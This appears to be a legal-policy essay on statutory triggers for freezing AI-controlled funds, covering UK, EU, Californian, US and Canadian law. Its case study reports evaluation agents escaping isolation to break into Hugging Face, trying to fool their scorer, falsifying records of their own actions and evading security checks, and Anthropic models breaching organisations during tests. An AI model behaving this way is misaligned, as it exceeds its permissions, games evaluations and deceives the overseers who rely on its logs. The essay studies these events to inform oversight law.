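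The government resisted the amendment in September on the grounds that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", as Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports. This is a strong objection to closing whole data centres, because hospitals, banks and utilities may depend on the same building as the faulty system. It is weaker against switching off a single AI system, which the amendment also allowed. The government could have asked for a rule requiring the minister to try the narrower order first.

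Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported another criticism, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Closing a data centre in Slough would not stop a model running in Virginia from harming a British hospital. The Lords version could apply to the model's foreign provider, but only if that provider was willing to obey or had enough business in Britain to lose.

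While the government resisted this power, it was asking Parliament for another with a much looser trigger. Its amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let the Secretary of State give "vendor-related directions" to organisations that provide essential services. The minister would only have to consider that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from an organisation's use of someone else's goods, services or facilities in connection with its network, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate.

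These directions could ban an organisation from using a product or require it to disable one, wherever the vendor is based. The minister could withhold the reasons on national security grounds and forbid the recipient to disclose that the direction exists. So the government could tell a power company to switch off its AI agents because they could create a risk, without showing that anything had gone wrong. Courts would still expect the minister to have acted rationally, but they would have much less to examine under the words "considers" and "could arise" than under NC12's three conditions.

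A minister can give a direction only to an organisation that regulations have named, individually or by type, and both Houses must normally approve those regulations in advance. If the regulations covered banks, a minister could order a bank to disconnect an AI agent that it used. The minister might also stretch the power and order the bank not to process payments that the agent had started, since a direction can require its recipient "not to do, a particular thing". That would in effect be a freeze, although Parliament would have approved the power to deal with risky suppliers.

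### The clause of October 2026

The government tabled its own AI clause on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help establish how AI cybersecurity incidents occur and prevent them from happening again. Consultation and more detailed regulations would follow. An incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent would trigger information gathering (quoted in Miller, *Cyber security*).

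Miller, of the company HelmGuard, objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had". One of HelmGuard's agents tried to fetch secrets from its live systems, and the company's defences stopped it. No incident resulted, so a report would be voluntary at most. Miller's objection matters because a company that never monitored its agents could argue that it had lost nothing. The alternative, loss of control, partly answers this, since a company that can no longer stop an agent has lost control whether or not it was monitoring it. But if its staff never had a way to stop the agent, the company could make the same argument again. A test based on present facts, such as whether anyone can now stop the agent, would avoid the problem.

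Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, and that the government introduced it too late for proper scrutiny. Her objection that the power allows too much once ministers have it and Miller's that the trigger catches too little could both be valid, because a narrow trigger does not limit how intrusive an inspection is.

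The Lords added the clause to the Bill, and MPs had debated it by late November. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what it would capture, and he replied that he might have to write to her, according to Miller. That uncertainty is tolerable for a power to collect information. But if the minister responsible for a freezing power could not name a case that met its trigger, an official would not be able to recognise one during an emergency.

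The Bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, which includes attack figures for November, still describes it as "upcoming". It also reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants other countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Neither NC12 nor the government's clause gives anyone the power to freeze an AI system's money.

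### The Civil Contingencies Act 2004

Britain already has a general emergency law that could be used to freeze such funds. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the monarch, on ministers' advice, make temporary regulations with nearly the force of an Act of Parliament. A senior minister can make them instead if waiting for the monarch would take too long. The regulations can allow property to be confiscated, with or without compensation, so they could also allow an account to be frozen.

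The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security. Damage to human welfare must take one of several listed forms, including loss of life, damage to property and disruption of a supply of "money, food, water, energy or fuel".

| | NC12 | Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 |
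|---|---|---|
| Cause | An AI system caused or contributed to it | Any |
| Timing | A compromise exists and poses a catastrophic risk | An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur |
| Belief | Reasonable grounds to believe | The person making the regulations must be satisfied |
| Necessity | No express test for a shutdown | Necessary, urgent and in due proportion |
| Parliament | Report within seven days, then a debate | Lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament, unless both Houses approve |
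| Expiry | None | 30 days at most, though ministers can make new regulations |

If an AI agent disabled Britain's payment systems so that wages did not arrive and shops could not take cards, that would be a disruption of a supply of money. Ministers could use the Act to freeze the accounts the agent was using. They could declare an emergency without proving that an AI system was responsible, which would help if investigators did not yet know the cause. The $200 million theft would probably not qualify, because one company's loss is unlikely to threaten serious damage to human welfare across a region.

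The definition is fairly loose. An event can qualify if it "may cause" one of the listed effects, which is about as weak a test as "capable of". It also covers any cause, so a bank run or a currency crisis could count as well as a rogue AI agent. The word "serious" narrows it, as do the tests of necessity and urgency. New rules count as necessary if, for example, relying on existing legislation would risk serious delay. If a court could freeze the account that afternoon, or the AI company could cut off the agent, ministers would struggle to show that they needed emergency regulations.

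The 30-day limit constrains ministers even when the definition is loose. To continue, they must make new regulations, show again that the conditions are met, and win another vote in both Houses. NC12 has a tighter definition but no expiry or renewal requirements, so a shutdown based on weak evidence could outlast emergency regulations based on strong evidence. Thirty days is still very long for a freeze on someone's money, because a business that cannot pay its staff may fail within two weeks. A drafter should therefore adopt the automatic expiry but make the period considerably shorter.

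Strict conditions also give ministers a reason to use other powers. The Covid-19 pandemic plainly threatened human life, but the government did not use the 2004 Act. It imposed lockdowns in England mainly under public health law, which allowed urgent regulations to run for 28 days before Parliament had to approve them. Ministers facing a rogue AI agent could make a similar choice if Parliament let them issue vendor-related directions under looser conditions and without a vote on each one.

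## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, tested against each definition

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The attack is a good test of the four definitions because the models clearly acted against their developer's wishes and both companies published detailed accounts. But the agents took data and login credentials rather than money, so the case can show whether a definition covers a loss of control but not whether a freeze would have helped.

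### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated from the internet and from each other, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed with each other.

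From July 8, agents reached the internet and left each other messages in a shared software service. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

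The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with its public models or datasets. It gave no figure for the damage. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on July 20 and announced this the next day.

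OpenAI and METR, which both published investigations on August 26, disagree about why the agents did it. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers to their tasks. METR found that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labeled learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding answers or other agents' records for about 30, but METR did not inspect these labels in detail.

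The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, but they did not submit them because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

### The result under each definition

| Definition | Deciding question | Answer | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
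| California, loss-of-control limb | Did anyone die or suffer an injury? | No reported case | Clear |
| California, deception limb | Did the agents deceive OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe? | Arguable | A court would have to settle it |
| EU, Article 3(49) | Was there serious harm to property? | Doubtful | A court would have to settle it |
| EU, Code of Practice | Was there a serious cybersecurity breach? | Yes | Fairly clear |
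| H.R. 9917 | Did it happen outside "structured testing"? | Depends on what counts as the test | A court would have to settle it |
| NC12 | Was there a catastrophic risk? | Probably not | Fairly clear now, less so on July 13 |

### California: did the agents deceive their developer?

The attack clearly falls outside three of California's four limbs. The loss-of-control and weights limbs require a death or injury, and the published accounts report neither. The third limb requires harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the accounts describe nothing close to that. The state official who said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" was right about these three limbs.

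The deception limb is harder to apply. METR found that the agents worked on ways to falsify records of their own actions, and that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsified entries it found were small, obvious experiments. The agents' written reasoning was mostly about fooling the scorer and rarely about fooling human reviewers. OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents were deceiving a scoring system, and that a scoring system is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. But the agents also frequently reasoned about evading automated security checks, some of them OpenAI's own, and the argument is weaker for those.

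The testing exclusion in this part of the definition probably would not help OpenAI. It covers only evaluations designed to get a model to deceive its developer, and ExploitGym tests hacking.

The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A lawyer for the state could quote OpenAI's own report, which calls the attack the first known case of a group of agents "acting offensively without authorization". OpenAI could answer that the hacking showed the increased risk and the deception added little to it. The condition seems to require the deception itself to demonstrate the risk, so the official's conclusion is defensible here too, though reaching it takes several contested steps.

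### The EU: copied data as damaged property

The agents did not function as OpenAI intended, which is enough to count as a malfunction under the European Commission's draft guidance. The malfunction must also have led to one of the four listed results. Nobody's health suffered, and the companies describe no serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Property harm is the most likely of the four to apply. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised servers and could not use them for a while, but it could restore them, which counts against serious harm under the draft. The copied code and data are harder to classify because Hugging Face still has them. It lost their secrecy, and the draft's test of damage above 5% of the purchase price gives no sensible way to value that. The rights category seems unlikely to apply, because the Commission restricts it to large-scale interference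 and OpenAI describes the private data as limited.

OpenAI could also rely on the act's exclusion of research and testing before release. The argument would be stronger for the research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market. But the GPT-5.6 Sol agents did much less of the damage. According to OpenAI, they ran code on one Hugging Face server and copied small amounts of private data. If a court counted only those agents' conduct, the case for serious harm to property would be weaker still.

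The voluntary Code of Practice is much clearer. Unauthorised administrator access to another company's systems is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading. The five days for a first report would have started on July 20, when OpenAI had grounds to suspect its own models. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the act itself also required a report, which is plausible only if a court takes a broad view of harm.

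### H.R. 9917: where does a test end?

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act introduced it in light of OpenAI's admission, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. But the U.S. House draft is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so whoever wrote the testing exclusion cannot have had this attack in mind.

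Without the exclusion, the attack would probably qualify. Falsifying the records looks like hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism, and the agents clearly bypassed restrictions without permission. The damage limb is doubtful because there is no damage figure to compare with $100 million, and the sabotage limb doesn't fit because no one reports that the agents obstructed a shutdown instruction.

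So the case depends on whether the attack happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI would argue that it happened within testing, because every agent was working on a task in an evaluation, and OpenAI reported that the incident occurred "during routine testing". The government would answer that a structured test has limits, that Hugging Face was never part of this one, and that anything the agents did on its servers was outside the test even though the test was still running.

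The government's reading is better, because OpenAI's would give the widest exemption to tests of the most dangerous abilities. But OpenAI's reading is at least as close to the ordinary meaning of the words, so a court might hesitate to expose a company to fines of $20 million a day on the less obvious reading.

A second gap is that a covered entity must have earned at least $500 million from the covered system, and OpenAI earned nothing from a research model it never sold. The government could point to OpenAI's commercial models, but the company would reply that those are different systems from the one behind most of the attack.

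### NC12: a risk that looked larger in July

An AI system certainly caused a compromise, but it is less clear whether the compromise affected a "relevant" network under British law. Even if it did, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

As of July 13, an unidentified AI system had recently held administrator access at Hugging Face, whose models other businesses download and build into their products. A minister who knew that much might have feared that someone had corrupted those models and that hospitals or banks would install them. Even then, several more things would have had to happen before essential services were disrupted on a large scale. By July 16, Hugging Face had checked its published software and found it clean, which left very weak grounds for believing that the attack threatened such a disruption.

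NC12's definition also leaves out unreleased systems, and only a small number of OpenAI staff could use the research model. The minister could have relied on GPT-5.6 Sol instead, but would then have shut down a widely used product because of an attack another model had led.

### What anyone could have certified, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion only after the weekend in which most of it took place. By July 16, it had concluded from more than 17,000 events in its logs that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end". It did not know which model the agents used or who was running them, and wrote that the "attacker" might be using an open model or a commercial one with its safeguards defeated.

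An official could therefore have certified on July 16 that an AI system was involved. But the evidence was also consistent with an attack by a criminal gang with good tools, and it did not show that anyone had lost control of an AI system. Establishing that required OpenAI's records, which OpenAI did not yet know were relevant. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

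OpenAI discovered the connection partly by luck. On July 19 an alert flagged unusual activity on its systems, which it did not at first link to Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack.

On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs before the attack.

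OpenAI could apparently have stopped the runs at any point, and it stopped the active ones soon after it began investigating the July 19 alert. Because nobody had tried and failed to stop the agents, a trigger that required a failed stop command would not have been met on any day of the attack. That result is sensible once the developer knows what its agents are doing, since stopping them is better than freezing funds, but it is much worse for the days when OpenAI, the only company able to stop them, didn't know they were attacking anyone.

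A developer's assurance that it has stopped a system also needs checking. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 the company found and shut down another version.

The evidence took weeks to assemble even though OpenAI cooperated. METR's team worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the dates the review covered, agreed on the review's seven questions with METR, and could redact non-public information from the published report. The roughly 285 transcripts that METR had during its first two visits contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR did not learn that agents had successfully falsified some records until its third visit, in mid-August, when OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set. A certifier who relied on the first batch would have made a finding about the agents' honesty without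 the most important evidence.

There was also far too much material for people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it.

The two August reports are also hard to reconcile on whether the records are reliable. OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if these were different records, but a judge would need to know which record to trust. In late July, just before its review began, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.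 METR could not run the research model in its own review because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack.

### Goals and conduct

The dispute about motive would matter most under H.R. 9917, whose loss-of-control limb depends on whether the developer or operator intended the system's goal. In July, OpenAI said that the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as Fortune (2026) reported. A lawyer could use that statement to argue that OpenAI intended the goal of solving the tasks, but not the means the agents used. But on METR's account, many agents were trying to fool the scorer, which nobody at OpenAI wanted. Some gave up their own chance of passing to help the others.

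OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which would help the government. But the answer still depends on how broadly one describes the goal. The same conduct could be described as trying to pass the test, which was intended, or as trying to fool the scorer, which was not.

None of the other definitions needs a finding about what the system was ultimately trying to achieve. The EU's and NC12's ask what the system did and what resulted or might result, and so does California's loss-of-control limb. California's deception limb falls in between, since someone has to show that the model used deception to get round its developer's controls, though not why it wanted to. (California's catastrophe limb can also raise a question of intention, where it depends on conduct that would be theft if a human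 did it.)

A freeze should depend on conduct rather than motive. Hugging Face could tell within days that an AI system had entered its servers without permission, but two teams with access to the agents' reasoning still disagreed about the agents' goal six weeks later. Motive could matter afterwards, for example when a court decides whether to extend an order, because an agent pursuing only a test score may be less likely to hide money than one trying to survive.

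### Anthropic's breaches and the testing exclusion

A second company disclosed the same problem within days. Anthropic said on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

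The results under the four definitions would be much the same. The report mentions no injuries, so California's loss-of-control limb would not apply, and three break-ins of this kind do not suggest a catastrophic risk under NC12. Harm to property is again the doubtful point under the EU definition, and the result under H.R. 9917 again depends on where the test ended. California's deception limb seems harder to satisfy than in OpenAI's case, because an agent in a misconfigured test may reach the outside world without deceiving anyone.

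These events were not isolated. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Developers test their most capable models before release, often with safeguards off, so a serious loss of control may well start in a test. A broad exclusion for testing would then rule out the cases an emergency power is meant to cover.

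Some exclusion for testing is still necessary. Evaluators deliberately put models in situations where they might lie, steal or resist shutdown, and a law that treated every instance of such behaviour as an emergency would penalise the companies that test most thoroughly. If an agent empties a simulated bank account against instructions during an evaluation, the test has worked and no official should be able to freeze any funds because of it.

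The exclusion should therefore depend on where the effects occur. It should cover any conduct, however alarming, whose effects stay within the systems, accounts and money set aside for the test. It should stop applying once the agent gains access to anything else without permission, even if the evaluation is still running, the model has never been released, or the operator's mistake made that access possible.

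The definition should not depend on who owns the affected systems or funds. OpenAI's agents also broke into parts of the company's own infrastructure unrelated to their tasks. If an agent in a similar test reached the developer's payroll account, employees would go unpaid even though the money belonged to the developer.

Leaving the test would not be enough for a freeze, because losing the exclusion only means that the ordinary conditions apply. On July 8, the first known step outside the test was a visit to a public web page. That would not meet a condition about moving money, and nobody should lose access to a bank account over it. This weakens the objection that developers would be discouraged from running dangerous tests because a small leak could expose them to an emergency order. The developer should have to show that the exclusion applies, because it designed the test and holds the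 records of what the test included.

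## Canada's account freezes of 2022 and the legal meaning of "emergency"

In February 2022, Canadian banks froze about 257 accounts without a judge's approval, under an emergency order aimed at protesters. The case did not involve AI, but it shows how courts apply a written trigger when people challenge an emergency freeze. Two courts have since held that the government had no authority to declare the emergency. Both accepted that the protests were a serious problem but found that they did not meet the statute's definition of an emergency. The Federal Court of Appeal's judgment of January 16, 2026, *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, sets out most of the facts and arguments.

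### The chain of definitions

Canada's Emergencies Act replaced the War Measures Act in 1988. Under the old law, a government proclamation was "conclusive evidence" that a war, invasion or insurrection existed, so courts could not question it. The first draft of the new law would have let Cabinet act if it was "of the opinion" that there was an emergency. Parliament changed this to require a belief "on reasonable grounds", and the responsible minister, Perrin Beatty, said the change would let people take the government to court.

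To find out what counts as a "public order emergency", a reader has to follow four steps through two statutes.

1. Cabinet must believe, on reasonable grounds, that a public order emergency exists and makes special temporary measures necessary.
2. The emergency must arise from "threats to the security of Canada" and be so serious that it is a national emergency.
3. "Threats to the security of Canada" has the same meaning as in the statute that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. That statute lists four kinds of activity. The relevant one here is activity directed toward or in support of "acts of serious violence against persons or property", threatened or actual, for a political, religious or ideological objective.
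4. A national emergency is an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. It must also either seriously endanger people's lives, health or safety and exceed a province's capacity or authority, or seriously threaten the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity.

This condition is hard to meet because every step must hold. It would also exclude most rogue AI agents. For example, an agent that disabled a port's payment system to score well on a test would have no political, religious or ideological objective, although the list's separate category for sabotage might cover it.

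### What the government did

Hundreds of vehicles and thousands of protesters reached Ottawa on January 28, 2022, to oppose Covid-19 restrictions, including a vaccination rule for cross-border truckers. Trucks blocked the city centre for about three weeks. Other protesters blocked border crossings, including one at Coutts, Alberta, where police seized 14 firearms and charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder.

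The government declared a public order emergency on February 14. The next day it ordered banks, credit unions, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and others to stop dealing with the property of any "designated person". A designated person was anyone engaged "directly or indirectly" in an activity that new emergency regulations prohibited, such as joining, travelling to or supporting a public assembly likely to lead to a breach of the peace. As the Federal Court of Appeal noted, the ban on support covered people who brought food or water to peaceful protesters. Those people were therefore designated persons, and their banks had to freeze their accounts.

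Between February 15 and 23, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) gave financial institutions information about roughly 57 people and entities, which led to about 257 account freezes. A finance department official told MPs on February 22 that the accounts frozen by then held about C$7.8 million. The order was in force for eight days. By the time the government revoked the declaration on February 23, the RCMP had already begun telling banks that it no longer believed the named people were taking part in the protests.

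### How banks learned whose accounts to freeze

The order didn't name anyone. Some of the names came from criminal investigations by the Ontario and Ottawa police, and the RCMP also gave the banks information about vehicles parked in downtown Ottawa. But banks also had to check for themselves, "on a continuing basis", whether any customer was a designated person, and neither the order nor the regulations explained how. When the banks asked the RCMP, it told them to "leverage the news" and use information from the internet and social media.

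The RCMP superintendent in charge confirmed under cross-examination that the police needed only a "bare belief" before acting. The order gave account holders no way to dispute their designation. It also made no exception for joint accounts, so a protester's spouse could lose access to the household's money. The government argued that an exception would have let protesters evade the freeze. That is true, but the same argument would justify freezing the account of anyone who might lend a protester money.

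The law thus set a strict test for declaring an emergency and almost none for choosing whose account to freeze. A statute on AI-controlled funds could easily repeat this mistake, because a sound finding that an agent is out of control doesn't show which accounts it can use. If the statute told banks to freeze accounts "connected with" the agent, each bank would have to guess which ones qualified, and a bank that feared a penalty would freeze too many. The official should have to identify each account and record the evidence that the agent can move money from it.

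The courts disagreed about whether the freezes themselves were unconstitutional. The Federal Court, which heard the case first, held that freezing an account was a "seizure" under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms and needed an objective standard. The Federal Court of Appeal disagreed, because the relevant section of the Charter protects privacy, not property. It found a breach only in the rules that made banks give customers' financial information to the police or the intelligence service without a warrant or other prior approval.

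The appeal court did not decide whether the freezes denied people due process under an older statute, the Canadian Bill of Rights. Two of the men who sued had their accounts frozen, but they did not raise that argument on appeal. So in Canada, at least for now, an account holder's main protection against an emergency freeze is the wording of the statute that authorises it.

### Were the blockades "serious violence"?

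Three of the five grounds in the government's declaration were economic: damage to the economy, damage to trade relations, and disruption to supplies of essential goods. The borrowed definition does not mention the economy, so the government had to fit these harms into the words "serious violence against persons or property".

The government argued that "threats to the security of Canada" should have a wider meaning in the Emergencies Act than in the intelligence statute, because the intelligence service investigates threats while Cabinet has to deal with emergencies. It said that using the intelligence statute's meaning would in effect let the service decide when Cabinet could act. It also argued that "serious violence" meant anything beyond minor acts such as throwing tomatoes at politicians, and that making a bridge unusable endangered people as much as damaging it would.

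| | Reading of the definition | View of the facts | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Wider than in the intelligence statute; covers blocking critical infrastructure | Cumulative threats of serious violence across the country | Yes |
| Rouleau Commission, 2023 | Words such as "threat" and "serious" leave room for reasonable disagreement | Sufficient, but not overwhelming | Yes |
| Federal Court, 2024 | At least bodily harm, or destruction of or damage to property | One clear case, at Coutts, which police had dealt with | No |
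| Federal Court of Appeal, 2026 | The same; purely economic harm does not count | Insufficient, and vague outside Coutts | No |

The Rouleau Commission was the public inquiry that the Emergencies Act requires after every use. Its head, Justice Paul Rouleau, reported in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's threshold. He said he reached this conclusion reluctantly and that reasonable, informed people could disagree. His job was to examine the circumstances of the declaration. He acknowledged that his findings did not bind the courts, which had to decide whether the declaration was lawful.

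In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled against the government. He accepted that the economic harm was "very real and concerning" but found that it was not violence. He also found that the government's other grounds would have satisfied this part of the test if the statute had not defined "threats to the security of Canada" by cross-reference. The ruling is strong evidence that the wording of a predicate can limit a power in practice.

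The Federal Court of Appeal agreed with him and rejected the wider reading for several reasons. Nine other federal statutes borrow the same definition, and if its meaning changed with the context, the same words could have up to eleven meanings. The government never explained precisely how the context changed the meaning. The powers in the Emergencies Act are also much more intrusive than the intelligence service's, so a difference in purpose would, if anything, justify a stricter reading. The court added that treating purely economic consequences as serious violence would "stretch beyond rationality the meaning of the words", and that the government's reading could cover protesters who blocked a pipeline or a railway.

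### What a borrowed definition does

The borrowed definition gave the judges a firm standard to apply. It was already established in Canadian law, and the parliamentary record showed that the drafters chose it because Parliament had recently examined it closely. A phrase written only for the Emergencies Act would have had no such history, and the government could more easily have argued that it meant whatever the crisis required.

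But Mosley had some sympathy for the view that the borrowed definition, written to restrain the intelligence service, is "ill-suited to serve as a threshold" for emergency powers. Rouleau recommended removing the cross-reference from the Emergencies Act. A blockade that cut off medicine or fuel might deserve an emergency response even if nobody were violent, but under the existing definition the government could not use this part of the Act until somebody threatened or used serious violence.

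For AI, the obvious definition to borrow is California's "critical safety incident". But a freezing statute that borrowed it would also adopt its requirement that a loss of control cause injury, which the $200 million theft does not meet. Officials would then be tempted to argue that a large enough financial loss amounts to "bodily injury" because people suffer when a company collapses. A court that followed the Canadian judges would reject that argument, and the money would be lost.

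Most of the harm that a freeze can prevent is financial, so a drafter should state in the text that financial loss counts, and how much loss is enough. The Canadian judges similarly said that Parliament can amend the definition in their own statute if it wants economic harm to count.

### "Any other law of Canada"

The government also failed the national emergency test. Police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge, the busiest blocked crossing, the day before the declaration. Hours before it, most provinces told the government that they could cope and that using the Act was unnecessary. The RCMP commissioner had written that the police had not yet "exhausted all available tools", and the Federal Court of Appeal found that Ottawa lacked police officers, not legal powers.

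The court read this last-resort condition fairly generously. It accepted that Cabinet doesn't have to check every statute before it acts, and that an existing law that applies counts as an alternative only if it would work in practice. But the government's written reasons never explained why existing laws were inadequate. The court acknowledged that the emergency measures, including the freezes, may have been helpful and effective, but said that convenience was not the test.

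A law that allows a freeze on AI-controlled funds only as a last resort should list the alternatives, since there are only a few: the operator or developer stops the agent, the bank voluntarily blocks its access, or a court issues an ordinary freezing order. The official could then record in a few lines why each had failed or would take too long, whereas a condition that refers to "any other law" would invite a much longer argument.

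### Acting on incomplete facts

The government's main reply is that ministers in a crisis must act on incomplete facts, while judges have years to examine the evidence. The Attorney General of Canada (2024) argued on appeal that Mosley had used "hindsight and an expanded record" to make his own findings, then judged Cabinet's decision against them. Mosley partly supported this argument, writing that he might have agreed to use the Act had he been in the ministers' position. The government also told the appeal court that it did not have to wait for violence to break out. In its later request to the Supreme Court, quoted in Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* (2026), it said the courts' approach "hamstrings governments' ability to respond effectively to future crises".

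The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that the threat did not have to be real, as long as Cabinet had reasonable grounds to believe in it at the time. On violence, the court relied largely on what the government knew then. The intelligence service had advised that there was no threat to the security of Canada as the service's own statute defines one. The final memo to the prime minister reached the opposite conclusion but warned that it "may be vulnerable to challenge". The memo promised a more detailed threat assessment, which nobody wrote.

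The complaint about hindsight is stronger on the question of whether other laws were adequate. The RCMP commissioner sent her view to the public safety minister's chief of staff, but she testified that she could not present it to the ministers' crisis group on February 13. The court also cited a police situation report that seems to date from the afternoon of February 14, possibly after the declaration, in which case ministers could not have relied on it. But even without those two documents, the government's own reasons did not explain why it needed new powers.

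It is better to allow for uncertainty by lowering the standard of proof than by loosening the definition, as the government tried to do. Mosley described reasonable grounds as the point where "credibly-based probability replaces suspicion". If a legislature required only suspicion for a hold of a few hours, an official could act on weak evidence, but it would still have to be evidence of a loss of control, for instance that an agent was moving money after its operator had tried to stop it. A looser definition would let an official freeze funds over other kinds of events, even if the evidence for them was strong.

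### Judgment after the freeze

Mosley ruled almost two years after the freezes ended, and the appeal court almost four. The government had argued that the case was moot because the measures were no longer in force. Mosley heard it anyway, partly because future governments needed guidance, but both rulings came too late to give anyone earlier access to their money. Parliament acted faster, but not fast enough to make much difference. The House of Commons approved the declaration on February 21, and the government revoked it the day after the motion reached the Senate. A strict definition can protect an account holder during a freeze only if someone independent applies it within days.

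A drafter also cannot assume that judges elsewhere would be as strict. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) describes "reflexive deference" to governments as the norm when common law courts review declarations of emergency.

The point is not settled even in Canada. The government asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal in March 2026 (CityNews, *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court*, 2026). The court granted it on October 22 (Supreme Court of Canada, docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, 2026) and had not ruled by early December. If it decides that judges should defer to Cabinet on what the definition means as well as on the facts, the definition would restrain a future government much less. A freezing statute could avoid that uncertainty by requiring the court to decide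 for itself what the trigger means.

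## US sanctions law and funds that no person controls

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of most US sanctions, is the main American power to freeze assets in an emergency. It might already cover some AI-controlled funds, but mostly by accident. It describes an emergency much more loosely than the Canadian statute does. Its firmest limit is that a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property. An AI system that has escaped its operator's control has no nationality, so the government's power to freeze its money would depend on who else has an interest in that money.

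### The three conditions

Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, a president who wants to block property must meet three conditions.

1. There is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the national security, foreign policy or economy of the United States, and its source is "in whole or substantial part" abroad.
2. The president declares a national emergency with respect to that threat.
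3. A foreign country, or a national of one, has "any interest" in the property.

The Act does not define an "unusual and extraordinary" threat. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using the Act's powers, and must immediately report why he believes the threat qualifies, but no one else has to agree. A new threat requires a new declaration, so a president cannot use an emergency over North Korean missiles to act against drug smugglers.

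An existing emergency declaration might be enough to cover an AI agent. President Obama's order of April 2015, which declared a national emergency over malicious cyber-enabled activities, lets the Treasury block the property of "any person" it finds responsible for certain cyber activities that threaten the United States. An official dealing with an agent that had hacked a bank would probably start with that order.

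The Act also lets the government block property "during the pendency of an investigation", before reaching any conclusion about the owner. The Act doesn't specify how strong the suspicion must be or how long the investigation may last. The foreign-interest condition still applies, and in practice it may be the only one of the three conditions that an account holder could contest at that stage.

That condition applies to holding property and to payments through banks, but the clause on "any transactions in foreign exchange" doesn't include it. If an agent tried to change dollars into euros, the government could argue that it may stop the exchange whoever owns the money, though the threat would still need a foreign source.

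### Making a domestic agent foreign

Suppose that in the $200 million theft by an AI agent discussed under California's law, the robbed company, the AI developer and the servers are all American. The case then fails two of IEEPA's conditions, because the threat has no foreign source and no foreigner has an interest in the money. The agent has no nationality and is not a legal person who can own property, and the money still belongs to the company.

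One changed fact could be enough to meet either condition.

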